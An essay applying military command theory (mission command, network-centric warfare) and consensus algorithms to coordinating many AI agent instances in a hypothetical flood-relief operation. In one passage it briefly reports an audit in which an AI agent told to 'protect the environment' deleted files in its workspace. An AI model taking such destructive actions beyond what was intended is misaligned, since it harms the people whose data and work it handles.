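The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies need central and local control at the same time but can't have both. His theory grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and uses two properties of a system, *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define interactive complexity as the potential for parts to affect one another in unplanned ways that operators can't see or immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly affects many others.

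Perrow thought tight coupling calls for central control. Trouble spreads too fast for discussion, so operators must carry out set procedures immediately and exactly, or their actions won't fit together. Complexity calls for local control, because nobody can write a procedure for an unforeseen combination of failures, and the people closest to it must be free to investigate and improvise. A nuclear plant has both properties, so its operators would have to obey strictly and use their own judgement at once. Perrow concluded that serious accidents in such systems are inevitable. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, he repeats his view that existing nuclear plants, which can't be broken up or decentralised, should be abandoned.

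Researchers who study what they call high-reliability organisations replied that some organisations do combine the two. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini pointed to aircraft carriers, where the Navy's chain of command applies but even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Karl Weick emphasised training, which leads people to respond to a crisis in the same way without waiting for an order. On this view, much of the central control takes place before the emergency. Kathleen Sutcliffe, another of these researchers, also argued for combining top-down and bottom-up control in an interview with AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site.

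Dulac and colleagues object that these organisations don't have the properties that worried Perrow. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. They divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. In peacetime, a carrier can delay landings or send aircraft elsewhere, and the sailor has authority only to stop a landing.

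The ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 is an example of failure in a system that was both complex and tightly coupled. Different people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers, the timetable and the ship's operation. Each decision could seem reasonable to the people who made it, but they did not know how their choices affected one another.

This objection seems right about the examples. Carriers and air traffic control show that central and local control can work together when there is some slack, but they don't show that this is possible in a system like the one Perrow described. Dulac and colleagues have another reason for thinking he was too pessimistic. The only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, such as backup parts, which makes a system more complex. Designers can often simplify a system or loosen its coupling instead.

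The relief agency could give each depot its own towns, as air traffic control gives each controller a sector. Any instance could hold a convoy at a bridge that might be unsafe, but only the director could send one out. Two depots would then rarely send water to the same town, but a depot with trucks to spare could not help the next district until somebody changed the boundary.

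## Mission command: orders that give the purpose and leave the method

Many armies use *mission command* to give subordinates more freedom than fixed boundaries allow. The commander tells subordinates what the operation should achieve, gives them resources and limits, and leaves the method to them. The central part of the order is the *intent*, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends. Subordinates can use the intent to improvise when the plan no longer fits.

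The opposite of mission command is *detailed command*. *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of US Marine Corps doctrine, describes it as central command through explicit orders, which work only if subordinates strictly obey them. In the chapter, the two are ends of a spectrum, and no commander relies entirely on either.

Mission command also goes further than delegation. A director who only delegates lets a depot decide matters such as which trucks to use, without necessarily telling it what the trucks are for. Under mission command, the subordinate knows the purpose and has a duty to act on it. According to the U.S. Army doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019), subordinates are "required, not just permitted" to take the initiative when their orders no longer apply. The commander stays responsible for the result.

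### From Prussia to the US Army

The US Army traces mission command to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806. Reformers saw that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, a history in the *Australian Army Journal*, treats those reforms as only a starting point and dates the real beginning to 1858, when Prince William of Prussia told his generals to stop intervening too early in their subordinates' work. His order explained that interference spoiled officers' enjoyment of the service and kept them from learning independence. Breech-loading rifles added a tactical reason by forcing armies to give up tightly packed columns and fight in smaller units.

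Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought that no plan could be certain beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted commanders to give only the most essential orders. A general who keeps intervening, he wrote, does work that belongs to others and "multiplies his own tasks" until he can't complete them all. A director with a thousand depots waiting in line has the same problem.

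Conservative officers objected that an army of independent junior leaders could no longer concentrate its full firepower in one place. The field manual of 1888 adopted the reformers' position, but the dispute continued into the twentieth century. Practice also remained uneven. The historian Marco Sigg studied three German divisions in the Second World War and found little independent action at the lower levels, partly because radio let superiors direct their units closely. (Live video and digital maps have since made such close control even easier.) A German training document from 1944 put adherence to orders at 95%. Generals, however, often used their freedom to go well beyond their orders, which Sigg attributes partly to ambition and rivalry.

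American regulations of 1905 already advised against detailed instructions when an order takes a long time to arrive and the situation may change on the way. The present manual names seven conditions for mission command:

- *Competence*: everyone is good at their own job.
- *Mutual trust*: commanders and subordinates are confident that they can rely on one another.
- *Shared understanding*: they have a common view of the situation, the purpose and the problems.
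- *Commander's intent*: the commander has stated the purpose and the desired end clearly.
- *Mission orders*: orders give the result to achieve and leave out the method.
- *Disciplined initiative*: subordinates follow the plan until it stops making sense, then act within the intent.
- *Risk acceptance*: both sides act under uncertainty and accept that some decisions will turn out badly.

The manual recommends tighter control for units that must coordinate closely, as in a river crossing or an air assault, than for units pursuing a retreating enemy. The army also doesn't always practise what it teaches. Joint Base Langley-Eustis, a US military base, quotes General Townsend as admitting that many soldiers find mission command "confusing or insincere".

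### Needing less information

The historian Martin van Creveld's *Command in War* (1985), which the Marine Corps chapter quotes, helps to explain why armies use mission command. Van Creveld argues that an organisation with less information than its task requires has only two remedies. It can process more information, or it can arrange itself and the task so that it needs less. If it does neither, he argues, it will perform worse.

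A relief agency can give its director a faster model and a longer context window to help it process more information. Mission command instead reduces the information the director needs, because a director whose depots choose their own routes doesn't have to know about every bridge. But the depots then need to know more, since a depot can't improvise well without knowing the purpose of the operation and its neighbours' tasks. Mission command therefore requires fewer messages during an operation but more training and briefing beforehand.

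Purposes usually change more slowly than roads, so an order that depends only on its purpose stays valid longer. Suppose an order has to last twelve hours and changes occur at random. If the order depends on roads that change once every four hours on average, it has a 95% chance of being out of date by the end (1 − e^(−3)). If it depends only on a purpose that changes once every ten days on average, the chance is 5%.

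An organisation can also do some of both. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, published by the US Army War College, recommends sending plenty of detailed data up the chain of command and short statements of intent down. The Marine Corps chapter describes a more selective method, the "directed telescope", in which a trusted observer watches a few chosen events and reports directly to the commander. A director of AI instances could read the full context of five depots out of a thousand and leave the rest alone.

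### Two orders and a failed bridge

Suppose the director wants Depot 14 to supply a town called Northfield. A detailed order might read:

> At 09:00, load six trucks with drinking water. Take the river road and the mill bridge to Northfield. Unload at the school, return by 14:00 and report.

An order with intent might read:

> Nobody north of the river should go without drinking water tonight. By 20:00, every town there should have two litres for each resident. You supply Northfield, and Depot 15 supplies Easton. Use up to eight trucks. Keep the ridge road free for ambulances. You remain responsible for Northfield until another depot confirms that it has taken over.

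At 10:00 the mill bridge fails. Under the detailed order, the trucks stop on the south bank while the instance reports and waits. The ridge road looks like the obvious detour, but the instance has no way of knowing that the ambulances need it. If the director is busy or the link is down, the water stays on the south bank.

With the other order, the instance knows that it has until 20:00 and can't use the ridge road. It can look for boats, or ask Depot 15 whether Easton has water to spare. It doesn't need the director's permission for either, but it should report what it has done.

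The purpose alone would not coordinate the two depots. Suppose the order lacked its last sentence. Depot 15 hears about the bridge and diverts its trucks to Northfield, while Depot 14 finds boats and delivers there too. Both have acted within the intent, but Easton gets nothing. This is divergence of plan, so the agents need an agreed rule as well as an intent. The US Army's manual therefore keeps a minimum of coordinating instructions in every mission order.

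### Sicily and the Marne

In July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered a force of about 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their planned landing zones. According to the U.S. Army, small groups attacked whatever was near them without waiting to regroup. They cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and ambushed enemy troops. The most exaggerated German reports put their strength at ten times the real figure.

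Coordination was much harder for the German right wing in 1914. The First and Second Armies advanced side by side through Belgium into France, each protecting the other's flank. *Timeline*, on a website about the campaign, records that on 2 August the high command put Alexander von Kluck's First Army under the control of Karl von Bülow, who led the Second. *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik*, from the same site, describes Kluck as a risk-taker and Bülow as a formalistic drillmaster, and reports friction between them from the start.

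Their superior was Moltke's nephew, also called Helmuth von Moltke, who tried to lead by short directives as his uncle had. The article argues that he probably misread his uncle, whose directives were short largely because communications were poor. The nephew's operations department had twelve officers to deal with eight armies on two fronts.

The younger Moltke was already worried about gaps between the armies during the campaign. Tuchman's *The Guns of August* puts the gap between Kluck's and Bülow's armies at twenty miles. Early in September, a French army attacked Kluck's flank near Paris. He turned west to meet it, which pulled his army further from Bülow's, and British and French troops advanced between them. Moltke stayed at his headquarters in Luxembourg and sent a staff officer, Richard Hentsch, with spoken instructions. *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 4* calls these instructions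 ambiguous and notes that it's still unclear whether Hentsch had the authority to order a retreat. Both armies retreated on what HistoryNet calls Hentsch's "recommendation".

Kluck had a good local reason to turn. Under the present US manual, he would have to weigh that reason against the risk of disrupting the whole operation, which he could hardly do without a clear picture of Bülow's position. He wasn't solely responsible for the failure, since nobody near the front had both the information and the authority to keep the armies together. The paratroopers didn't depend on one another in this way. A group could do damage wherever it landed, and the confusion caused by scattered attacks even helped. Initiative is much safer when separate actions have little need to fit together.

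### How often subordinates guess right

Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer and researcher, tested how well commanders convey their intent to subordinates. Four battalion commanders each received a brigade order based on a real training scenario and had a week to turn it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then took a week to write their own orders and brief them back.

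Shattuck next gave each company commander two unexpected situations. In one, the company could not complete its assigned mission but could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, it had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said what they would expect each company to do, then compared this with the company commanders' answers.

Sixteen company commanders each faced two surprises, and their battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 resulting decisions (53%) matched their intent. Shattuck thought this was too generous. Three decisions matched only by luck, because the company commander had misread the situation. Three more were substantially different, but the battalion commander had accepted them because the officer was thinking along the right lines. Without these six, 11 decisions (34%) matched.

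The officers who matched first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, went back to the statement of intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with their neighbours. Those who didn't match generally hadn't referred to the intent. Some stuck to their assigned mission even though events nearby threatened the larger aim, and some wouldn't act without more information. In a few cases, the two officers meant different things by a technical term such as "delay".

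These officers had worked for their battalion commander for between a week and 21 months, and the longer-serving ones did not clearly do better, though sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect. When there is a mismatch, the company commander may have a better idea than the superior, but the superior can't predict what the company will do and so can't plan around it. If each of four companies matches 53% of the time, independently of the others, all four match only 8% of the time.

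### Which conditions copies meet by construction

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that human commanders should tell military robots their intent and let the robots act within it, instead of controlling each step. Their table of the seven principles of mission command rates competence and risk acceptance as suited to machines, mutual trust as unsuited, and the other four as "yes and no". The ratings come from work that Bunker published in 2020, before today's language models existed. They also concern machines under a human commander, whereas the director of a population of AI instances may be another copy of the same model.

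*Competence* is the condition that copies meet most fully just by being copies. An army has to assess each captain, but an agency can test one instance and learn about all of them, provided they have the same tools. The instances also share the same gaps in skill. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) cites test results in which one Anthropic model succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes an expert 30 hours. The same model failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. In a company of soldiers, someone else could probably have done the short task.

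Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, runs dozens of AI agents in his basement as a hobby. The agents look for underpriced AI hardware and follow his intent even when they can't reach him. He says he learned to convey intent by first failing at it. As he points out, nobody audits the project, so it shows that agents can work this way but not how reliably they do.

*Mutual trust* comes partly from shared weights. Soldiers need to believe that their commander will support them after an honest mistake, but Nichols observes that an AI agent has no career to lose. An instance can also expect another copy to be about as capable as itself. Hepworth and colleagues object that a machine can't return a commander's trust, but this matters less if trust serves only to predict what the others will do. Whether a particular report deserves belief still depends on the sender's context, because an instance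 that has read a false message about the bridge may pass it on in good faith.

*Shared understanding* similarly has two parts. Copies have learned the same vocabulary, so they should seldom disagree about what a word like "delay" means in the same context. The Marine Corps chapter calls this kind of mutual understanding, which requires few messages, "implicit communication", and people need long training together to achieve it. But copies learn about the current state of the roads only through their contexts.

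Copies of a model can agree very often when they all have the same facts. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) tested seven models on dividing up goals within a team, querying copies of the same model separately about how to resolve conflicts. Over 8,511 conflicts, copies of five of the models agreed in the first round more than 90% of the time, and copies of the best model, Gemma 4 12B, agreed 99.0% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with Shattuck's, because the copies had to match each other rather than a superior's wishes. Even rare disagreements also become likely in large populations. If copies agree 99% of the time, the chance that they agree at the first attempt on all of 100 independent conflicts is 37%.

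*Commander's intent* has to be in each instance's context. A computer can send it word for word to a thousand instances, without the distortion that occurs when officers restate it at each level. The words may still be too vague. In *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026), researchers told an AI agent only to "protect the environment", and it deleted some of the files in its workspace. They suspect that it took "environment" to mean its project folder, and that notes from earlier runs contributed. Copies with the same notes might all make this error, while copies with different notes might interpret the order differently. Neither problem is likely if the order describes the desired end as well as the purpose.

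Identical copies make such misunderstandings easier to find. Before the flood, the director could repeat Shattuck's exercise by writing down what it would want done in each of a few hundred surprises, such as a failed bridge or an unexpected surplus. Fresh instances, given only the intent and a depot's briefing, would then say what they would do in the same situations. An army can't spare its captains for so many rehearsals, and the captains would remember the earlier ones.

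*Mission orders* depend on how the director writes them, and a director can leave out the wrong details even when the instances share weights. It might not mention the ambulances on the ridge road because they are in its context and it overlooks that they aren't in the depot's.

*Disciplined initiative* requires an agent to recognise when an order no longer fits and to know when to ask. Training gives copies of a model the same general tendency to obey, improvise or ask, but how they act on it depends on the context. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) removed essential details from tasks and let the agents ask for them. In ScienceWorld, a simulated setting for science tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 62 of these incomplete tasks that it had solved with the full description, and in 59 of them it asked no questions. These figures cover only failures, so they don't show how often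 the model asked overall, but they do show that an agent can fail to notice missing information or to ask for it.

Agents can also fail by improvising too much or too little. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted user reports of failed delegation and found broken instructions in 13.0%, departures from the expected course in 11.5%, and failure to adapt to changed circumstances in only 0.5%. The last figure may be low because users notice a broken instruction more easily than a missed chance to adapt. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) found that when a plan failed for reasons outside the agents' control, they often didn't pursue another, even with few alternatives to search through. Models have improved greatly since then, but a depot facing a failed bridge still needs the ability to find another plan.

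*Risk acceptance* may suit machines because, as Hepworth and colleagues argue, they can put a number on a risk and then act. The director still has to state how much risk the agency will tolerate, and that limit has to account for what happens if every copy reasons alike. A depot can sensibly send out its last reserve truck if its neighbours still have theirs, but if a thousand depots do so on the same afternoon, the region has no reserve left.

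## Network-centric warfare: a shared picture and the pull toward micromanagement

Information about neighbouring depots' reserves would show whether a depot could safely send out its last truck. In the 1990s, US military planners hoped that computer networks would give every ship, aircraft and vehicle this kind of information, so that units could coordinate with far fewer orders. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka set out the idea, called *network-centric warfare*, in the January 1998 issue of the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings*.

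### From a network to self-synchronisation

According to the theory, a good network lets units share what they observe. This gives each unit better information and gives all of them *shared awareness*, a common understanding of where everyone is and what is going on. Units can then coordinate without an order from above. The theory's supporters call this *self-synchronisation* and expect it to make the force act faster and fight better.

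Alberts, Garstka and Stein write in *Network Centric Warfare* that self-synchronisation needs two or more well-connected units, shared awareness, a set of rules, and something useful that one unit can do for another. In one of their examples, sensors in tanks report how much fuel is left, and a supply unit following an agreed rule sends more before anyone asks.

The rules are easy to overlook, but they're needed because a shared picture doesn't determine who should act, as with the depots that all sent water to the same town. Without a rule, a shared picture can even make things worse, because every depot that sees the need may send a truck.

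The book's most striking result comes from Fleet Battle Experiment Delta, part of an exercise in Korea in October 1998 that mixed real and simulated forces. The defenders had to stop hundreds of boats carrying North Korean special forces. Helicopters and aircraft from several services shared one picture of the boats and coordinated their attacks from the bottom up. They finished in half the time that the traditional way of fighting took and let through about a tenth as many boats. But the units had both a better picture and more freedom to act on it, so a central commander with the same picture might have done as well.

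Alberts and his co-authors acknowledged that network-centric warfare was at an early stage, calling it "far more a state of mind than a concrete reality". Others doubted the theory itself. In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, Hammes criticized Cebrowski and Garstka for supporting their claims about war with studies of companies. Unlike most customers, an enemy will try to jam the network or feed it false information.

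A network can also strengthen a director. In the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, ships and early-warning aircraft pool their radar data, and an air defence commander uses the common picture to decide which ship fires at each incoming missile. When a person can't decide fast enough, a computer can assign the weapons instead. Alberts and colleagues also report that digital links cut the time a US Army division needed to develop a plan from 72 hours to 12, and the time to answer a call for artillery fire from three minutes to half a minute. Both improvements make central command faster without giving any unit more freedom.

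### Moving decisions outward

Better information does a subordinate little good if somebody else still makes the decision. In 1972 the US Navy introduced the F-14A fighter, whose radar gave crews a much clearer view than the previous fighter's had. For six years, controllers in ships and radar aircraft kept directing crews to their targets as before. In a 1978 exercise, F-14A crews were tracking Australian bombers on their radar when a controller on a ship sent them away towards targets that didn't exist. The next year the Navy adopted *command by negation* throughout the fleet, which let crews engage targets at will unless a commander told them otherwise.

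Under command by negation, subordinates act unless their commander objects, so a slow reply no longer holds up actions the commander would have approved. Suppose depots need permission for every truck trip, the director takes half an hour to answer, and it refuses one request in twenty. Twenty trucks then wait half an hour so that the director can stop one of them. If trucks instead leave at once unless the director objects, nineteen lose no time and the twentieth drives the wrong way for half an hour before it turns back. That works well for trucks, but it would be a bad rule for opening a floodgate, which nobody can undo half an hour later.

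*Power to the Edge*, by Alberts and Hayes, proposed a more thorough reorganisation of armed forces. In an *edge organisation*, information and the right to decide move outward from headquarters to the members dealing directly with events. All members are connected. They post what they know where others can find it and retrieve what they need, so headquarters doesn't have to guess who needs which information. Leaders emerge as the work requires. Alberts and Hayes thought this was the right response to the uncertainty and complexity of military operations in the 21st century.

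*The Problem with Network Centric Warfare* objects that because the US services have different cultures, self-synchronised forces would sometimes do more harm than good. It recommends that commanders use a blend of styles until the services have trained together better and agreed on a common doctrine.

### Fighters with and without a data link

The best data on shared awareness come from a trial that the US Air Force ran in the mid-1990s at the request of Congress. F-15 pilots flew more than 12,000 sorties in mock battles ranging from two fighters against two to eight against sixteen. Some F-15s had only voice radio. Others also had Link 16, a data link that shows each pilot the aircraft that any member of the group has detected. An AWACS radar aircraft guided the F-15s in both cases, and their opponents had only voice radio.

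| | Opponents shot down per F-15 lost, voice only | The same, with Link 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 |

By day, F-15s made up 24% of all aircraft lost when they had only voice radio, and 11% when they had Link 16. At night, their share fell from 22% to 10%.

RAND, a US research institute, examined the reasons in its *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005). An AWACS controller could read out about three aircraft positions every ten seconds. A four-against-four battle involved nine aircraft, counting the AWACS, so the controller could keep at most three positions less than ten seconds old by voice. A jet flying at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres in that time. The pilots also had to turn the spoken reports into a mental map while listening to the next ones. Link 16 has 128 time slots a second, each with room for one aircraft's position, and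 it draws the map on a screen.

Pilots told RAND that with the link they spent less time working out where everyone was. The wingman, who had mostly guarded the leader against surprise, could now attack as well. Pilots could steer into a good position before their own radar found the enemy. They could also chase an opponent towards colleagues waiting with their radars off, which RAND gives as an example of self-synchronisation.

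The trial is strong evidence that a shared picture helps, but weaker evidence of how it helps. RAND had no measurements of how pilots built up their awareness or made decisions during the fights, and relied on formal interviews with two pilots and discussions with four others. The trial also didn't compare central command with local autonomy, since AWACS guided both groups. The groups were also small. A pilot can take in nine aircraft on one screen, but a depot's instance with a map of a thousand depots would need a way to pick out the few that matter to it.

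### Hierarchies and edge teams in the laboratory

Researchers use a laboratory game called ELICIT to vary the organisation itself. Seventeen players try to work out who is planning a fictitious terrorist attack, on what target, where and when. Each player receives four of the 68 clues, two at the start, one after five minutes and one after ten, and no player can solve the puzzle from their own clues alone.

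In *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations*, Leweling and Nissen (2007) reported 16 sessions with 68 people, mostly graduate students with military or government experience. In the hierarchy, an overall leader had four team leaders, each with three analysts. Each team worked on one of the four questions and could use only its own shared screen, while the overall leader could use all four screens. In the edge organisation, nobody had a rank and everyone could use every screen. In both, a player could send a clue directly to anyone.

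Edge players answered after about 34 minutes on average, and players in the hierarchy after about 43. Accuracy did not differ significantly. The speed advantage came from the sessions in which players could also send one another postcards with their current theory of the whole plot. In those sessions, players in the hierarchy took about 14 minutes longer than edge players. Without postcards, the two groups were about equally fast.

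The rules for postcards may explain this. In the hierarchy, players could send them only to their direct superior or subordinates, so a theory had to pass through the leaders to move between teams. Edge players could send them to anyone. Players could share clues freely in both forms, so the hierarchy seems to have been slow to exchange interpretations, though it exchanged facts quickly enough. In both forms, players who received postcards gave more accurate answers.

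The comparison without postcards is less reliable because one group played only as an edge organisation and a different group played only as a hierarchy. The two groups with postcards played both ways. One became more than twenty minutes slower when it changed from edge to hierarchy, and the other became about a quarter of an hour faster when it changed from hierarchy to edge. But the edge players had more freedom and saw more screens, so the experiment can't separate the effect of deciding for oneself from the effect of better information.

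Stanton, Walker and Sorensen, in *Phase Space Shifts in Command Structures in Networked Systems*, used ELICIT records from seven sites in five countries to map who had actually communicated with whom. Both the hierarchies and the edge teams had drifted towards a star network, in which information flows to one central member. At five of the seven sites, the edge teams were more star-like than the hierarchies.

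Stanton and colleagues think the task was responsible. The puzzle has one fixed answer, and collecting the clues in one place helps people find it. They suggest testing the two forms on a task that keeps changing and has no fixed end. Flood relief is such a task, so the speed of edge teams at ELICIT is only weak evidence about how depots should work. Still, people who could communicate however they liked chose to gather the information centrally.

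### Takur Ghar and the road to Baghdad

In the wars that followed, live information often reached headquarters more easily than it reached the front. On 7 October 2001, a CIA drone filmed vehicles leaving the suspected hideout of the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. The video streamed live to the CIA's headquarters, the Pentagon, and commanders in Florida and Qatar, according to Military Embedded Systems' *"Kill TV," decision science, AI, and the Kill Web*.

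Five months later, a Navy SEAL named Neil Roberts fell from a helicopter onto Takur Ghar, an Afghan mountain held by enemy fighters. Seven Americans, including Roberts, died in the battle that followed. Officers in Oman, hundreds of miles away, were watching video from a Predator drone. SOFREP, a military news site, reports that they thought they understood the situation better than the ground force commander, who could see the mountain from his command vehicle. A headquarters in another country then took over the recovery operation from him.

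*Pitfalls of Technology*, a case study of the battle, likewise finds that higher headquarters overestimated how much they could learn from the video. It adds that what people see in live pictures may depend on what they already expect. A press report from that month, which survives in Techdirt's *Beaming The Battlefield Home* (2002), says that hours of live video made distant officials feel "unusually close to the battlefield", and that US commanders already considered this one of the problems.

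In Iraq a year later, a commander was free to act, but the network did not show him the size of the force approaching. Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone led an American armoured battalion that seized a bridge near Baghdad on 2 April 2003. The Wilson Quarterly's *Army Lite* recounts that he received a report of one Iraqi brigade moving towards him, but three came, with between 5,000 and 10,000 soldiers and dozens of armoured vehicles. He had 1,000 soldiers, 30 tanks and 14 other fighting vehicles. "We got nothing until they slammed into us," he told Technology Review.

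Marcone's battalion won anyway. But RAND researchers who studied the whole campaign found a "digital divide", with front-line troops cut off from the intelligence network. Opinions of the network depended a good deal on where people served. Headquarters and signals staff stressed its reach, while the 1st Marine Division denied that it shared a common picture with anyone outside the division.

The theory of self-synchronisation assumes shared awareness, which never reached Marcone. His experience therefore doesn't refute the theory, but it does show how difficult that assumption is to meet. Moving armoured units are hard to keep connected, and they have the greatest need to know what is coming towards them.

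### Why superiors intervene more when it is cheap

A link that carries information to a subordinate usually also lets a superior watch and give orders with very little effort. A superior who once had to ask for a report, wait for it and send a messenger back would intervene only when a lot was at stake.

Suppose a director overestimates the benefit of each intervention by ten minutes of driving time. If intervening takes half an hour of the director's time, it steps in only when it expects to save the depot more than half an hour, so the depot gains at least twenty minutes. If intervening takes one minute, the director also steps in when it expects to save two minutes, and the depot then loses eight. The director's judgement is no worse, but it now makes small corrections that it used to skip because of the effort, and those are the ones that slight overconfidence turns into mistakes.

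*Micromanagement*, the habit of directing details that subordinates could settle themselves, can also reinforce itself. Subordinates who expect to be overruled learn to wait, so the superior has to make more decisions and the backlog grows.

Video makes overconfidence more likely because it shows where things are much more clearly than why they are there. A truck stopped at a bridge for twenty minutes looks idle from above, but the driver may be waiting for an engineer to check whether the bridge will hold.

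Having more people watch the video doesn't necessarily help. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* describes a 2010 US operation in Afghanistan. The unit analysing a drone's video doubled up every position to follow three vehicles and dozens of people, but the extra analysts had the same narrow view as the others. Meanwhile, the drone's crew and the troops on the ground exchanged increasingly ominous remarks, which strengthened the impression of a threat. The passengers were civilians, and an air strike killed many of them.

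The political scientist P. W. Singer calls commanders who use such links to run small actions "tactical generals". One of his examples is a four-star general who watched drone video for two hours, ordered an air strike on a compound, and chose the size of the bomb. The general had a fair reason to look for himself, since he would have to answer for any civilian deaths. He may also have had more experience and a calmer place to think than anyone near the compound. But for those two hours he was doing a junior officer's job instead of his own, which no junior officer could do for him.

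Intervention is easier to justify when the problem is between units. In 1914, a live map would have shown Moltke the gap opening between Kluck's and Bülow's armies, and one early order might have closed it. Quick correction could also have helped Shattuck's company commanders, who matched their superior's intent in only about half their decisions.

In Ukraine, live views of the battlefield have become routine well below the level of generals. Ukrainian forces combine drone video and other reports in a digital system called Delta, and officers in command posts can watch an attack while talking by radio to the soldiers in the picture. This can save lives, because a drone operator can see behind the line of trees that blocks the view of a soldier in a trench. The same feed and radio would also let a brigade commander move a single squad, bypassing its company and battalion officers. If jamming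 then cuts the picture during an attack, a squad that is used to step-by-step directions has to manage without them.

### A director that can read every record

A director of AI instances can learn much more than a commander watching video, because it can read a worker's whole context, including its written reasoning. If a worker has stopped, the director can find out why, provided the worker wrote down the reason. To intervene, it only has to add a line to the worker's context, so the pull toward micromanagement is at least as strong as with a video link. An instance has no rank to defend, but a director told to find and fix problems will probably find something to correct in almost any long record.

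The director also can't read all the records at once. At 128,000 tokens each, a thousand full records total 128 million tokens, and a million-token window holds only seven. Seven happens to be the top of the traditional range for how many subordinates one officer can manage, which Alberts and colleagues give as five, plus or minus two. The director has to choose which records to open, and if it chooses by what it already expects to find, it may make the same kind of mistake as the officers who watched Takur Ghar.

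Command by negation would give the director much less to read. Each depot could post one line with a truck's load, destination and departure time, and send the truck unless the director objects. At 50 tokens a line, a thousand depots would produce 50,000 tokens, which fits easily into one context window. The director could look for lines that clash, such as two deliveries of water to one town, and open the full records only for those depots. It would intervene where it knows more than the depots do, and leave the choice of road to the instance that has spoken to the driver.

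The depots also need to see the lines. If only the director can see them, an instance whose neighbour has just sent out its last truck may learn of it as late as Marcone learned about the other two brigades.

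## Consensus and flocking algorithms: how network shape limits agreement

Depots don't all have to read one list to agree on a figure. Suppose the agency wants every depot to know how much drinking water the average depot holds, since multiplying this by 1,000 gives the total for the region. Each depot can start with its own stock as an estimate and keep moving the estimate towards those of the few depots it has a link to. Control theorists call a procedure like this a *consensus algorithm*. How fast it works, and whether it works at all when messages arrive late, depends on the *network shape*, meaning which agents can communicate with which. (Engineers call this topology.)

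### Averaging with neighbours

In the simplest such procedure, which Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, describe, each agent follows the rule

dxᵢ/dt = Σ (xⱼ − xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is agent i's estimate, dxᵢ/dt is how fast it changes, and the sum runs over the agents j that i has a link to. If a depot's estimate is 10 tonnes and its two neighbours have 13 and 9, the differences are +3 and −1, so its estimate rises at 2 tonnes per unit of time. Each link can also have a weight that sets how strongly the agents react to a difference, but all the weights are 1 for now.

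Each link changes the estimates of the two agents it connects by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the sum of all the estimates stays constant. If the links connect the whole group, directly or indirectly, the estimates approach the average of the starting values. Even a million agents with six contacts each can find their average this way.

The rules for all the agents fit into one equation, dx/dt = −Lx, where x is the list of their estimates. L is the *graph Laplacian*, a table with one row and one column for every agent. An agent's row has its number of links on the diagonal, −1 in each neighbour's column, and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying L by x gives, for each agent, the total amount by which its estimate exceeds those of its neighbours.

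Any disagreement among n agents is a mixture of n − 1 basic patterns, each of which shrinks at its own steady rate without changing shape. For example, the north might be too high and the south too low, or every second depot might be too high. The rates are the eigenvalues of L, written λ, and after a time t a pattern has shrunk to e^(−λt) of its original size. L also has an eigenvalue of 0, for the unchanging state in which everyone agrees. The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, belongs to the pattern that lasts longest, so it sets the speed of agreement. That pattern shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, in a time of 1/λ₂, and is often a division between two large groups with few links between them.

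### Reacting to old news

Suppose every agent learns of each difference only after a delay τ (tau). It then goes on correcting a difference that has already closed, and overshoots. A pattern with eigenvalue λ now follows

dy/dt = −λ y(t − τ).

When the delay is exactly at the network's limit, the pattern oscillates forever with constant amplitude, as y = cos(λt) does. The left side of the equation is then −λ sin(λt) and the right side is −λ cos(λt − λτ), which are equal when λτ = π/2. With a longer delay, each overshoot is bigger than the last.

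The pattern with the largest eigenvalue, λmax, reaches this limit first. The agents therefore agree only if

τ < π/(2λmax).

Olfati-Saber and Murray published this result in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004). They assume that the delay is the same on every link and that an agent compares its neighbour's old estimate with its own estimate from that same earlier moment.

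### A star, a ring and a random network

The table applies these two rules to three networks of 1,000 agents. In the star, every agent is linked only to one hub. In the ring, each agent is linked to its two neighbors. In the random network, each agent is linked to ten others anywhere in the network.

| | Links | λ₂ | λmax | Time to shrink disagreement by a factor e | Longest delay tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
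| Star | 999 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.0016 |
| Ring | 1,000 | 0.00004 | 4 | 25,000 | 0.39 |
| Random | 5,000 | about 4 | about 16 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The ring's eigenvalues are 2 − 2cos(2πk/1,000) for k from 0 to 999. Apart from the zero eigenvalue, those of the random network lie in or near the range 10 ± 2√9, which is 4 to 16.

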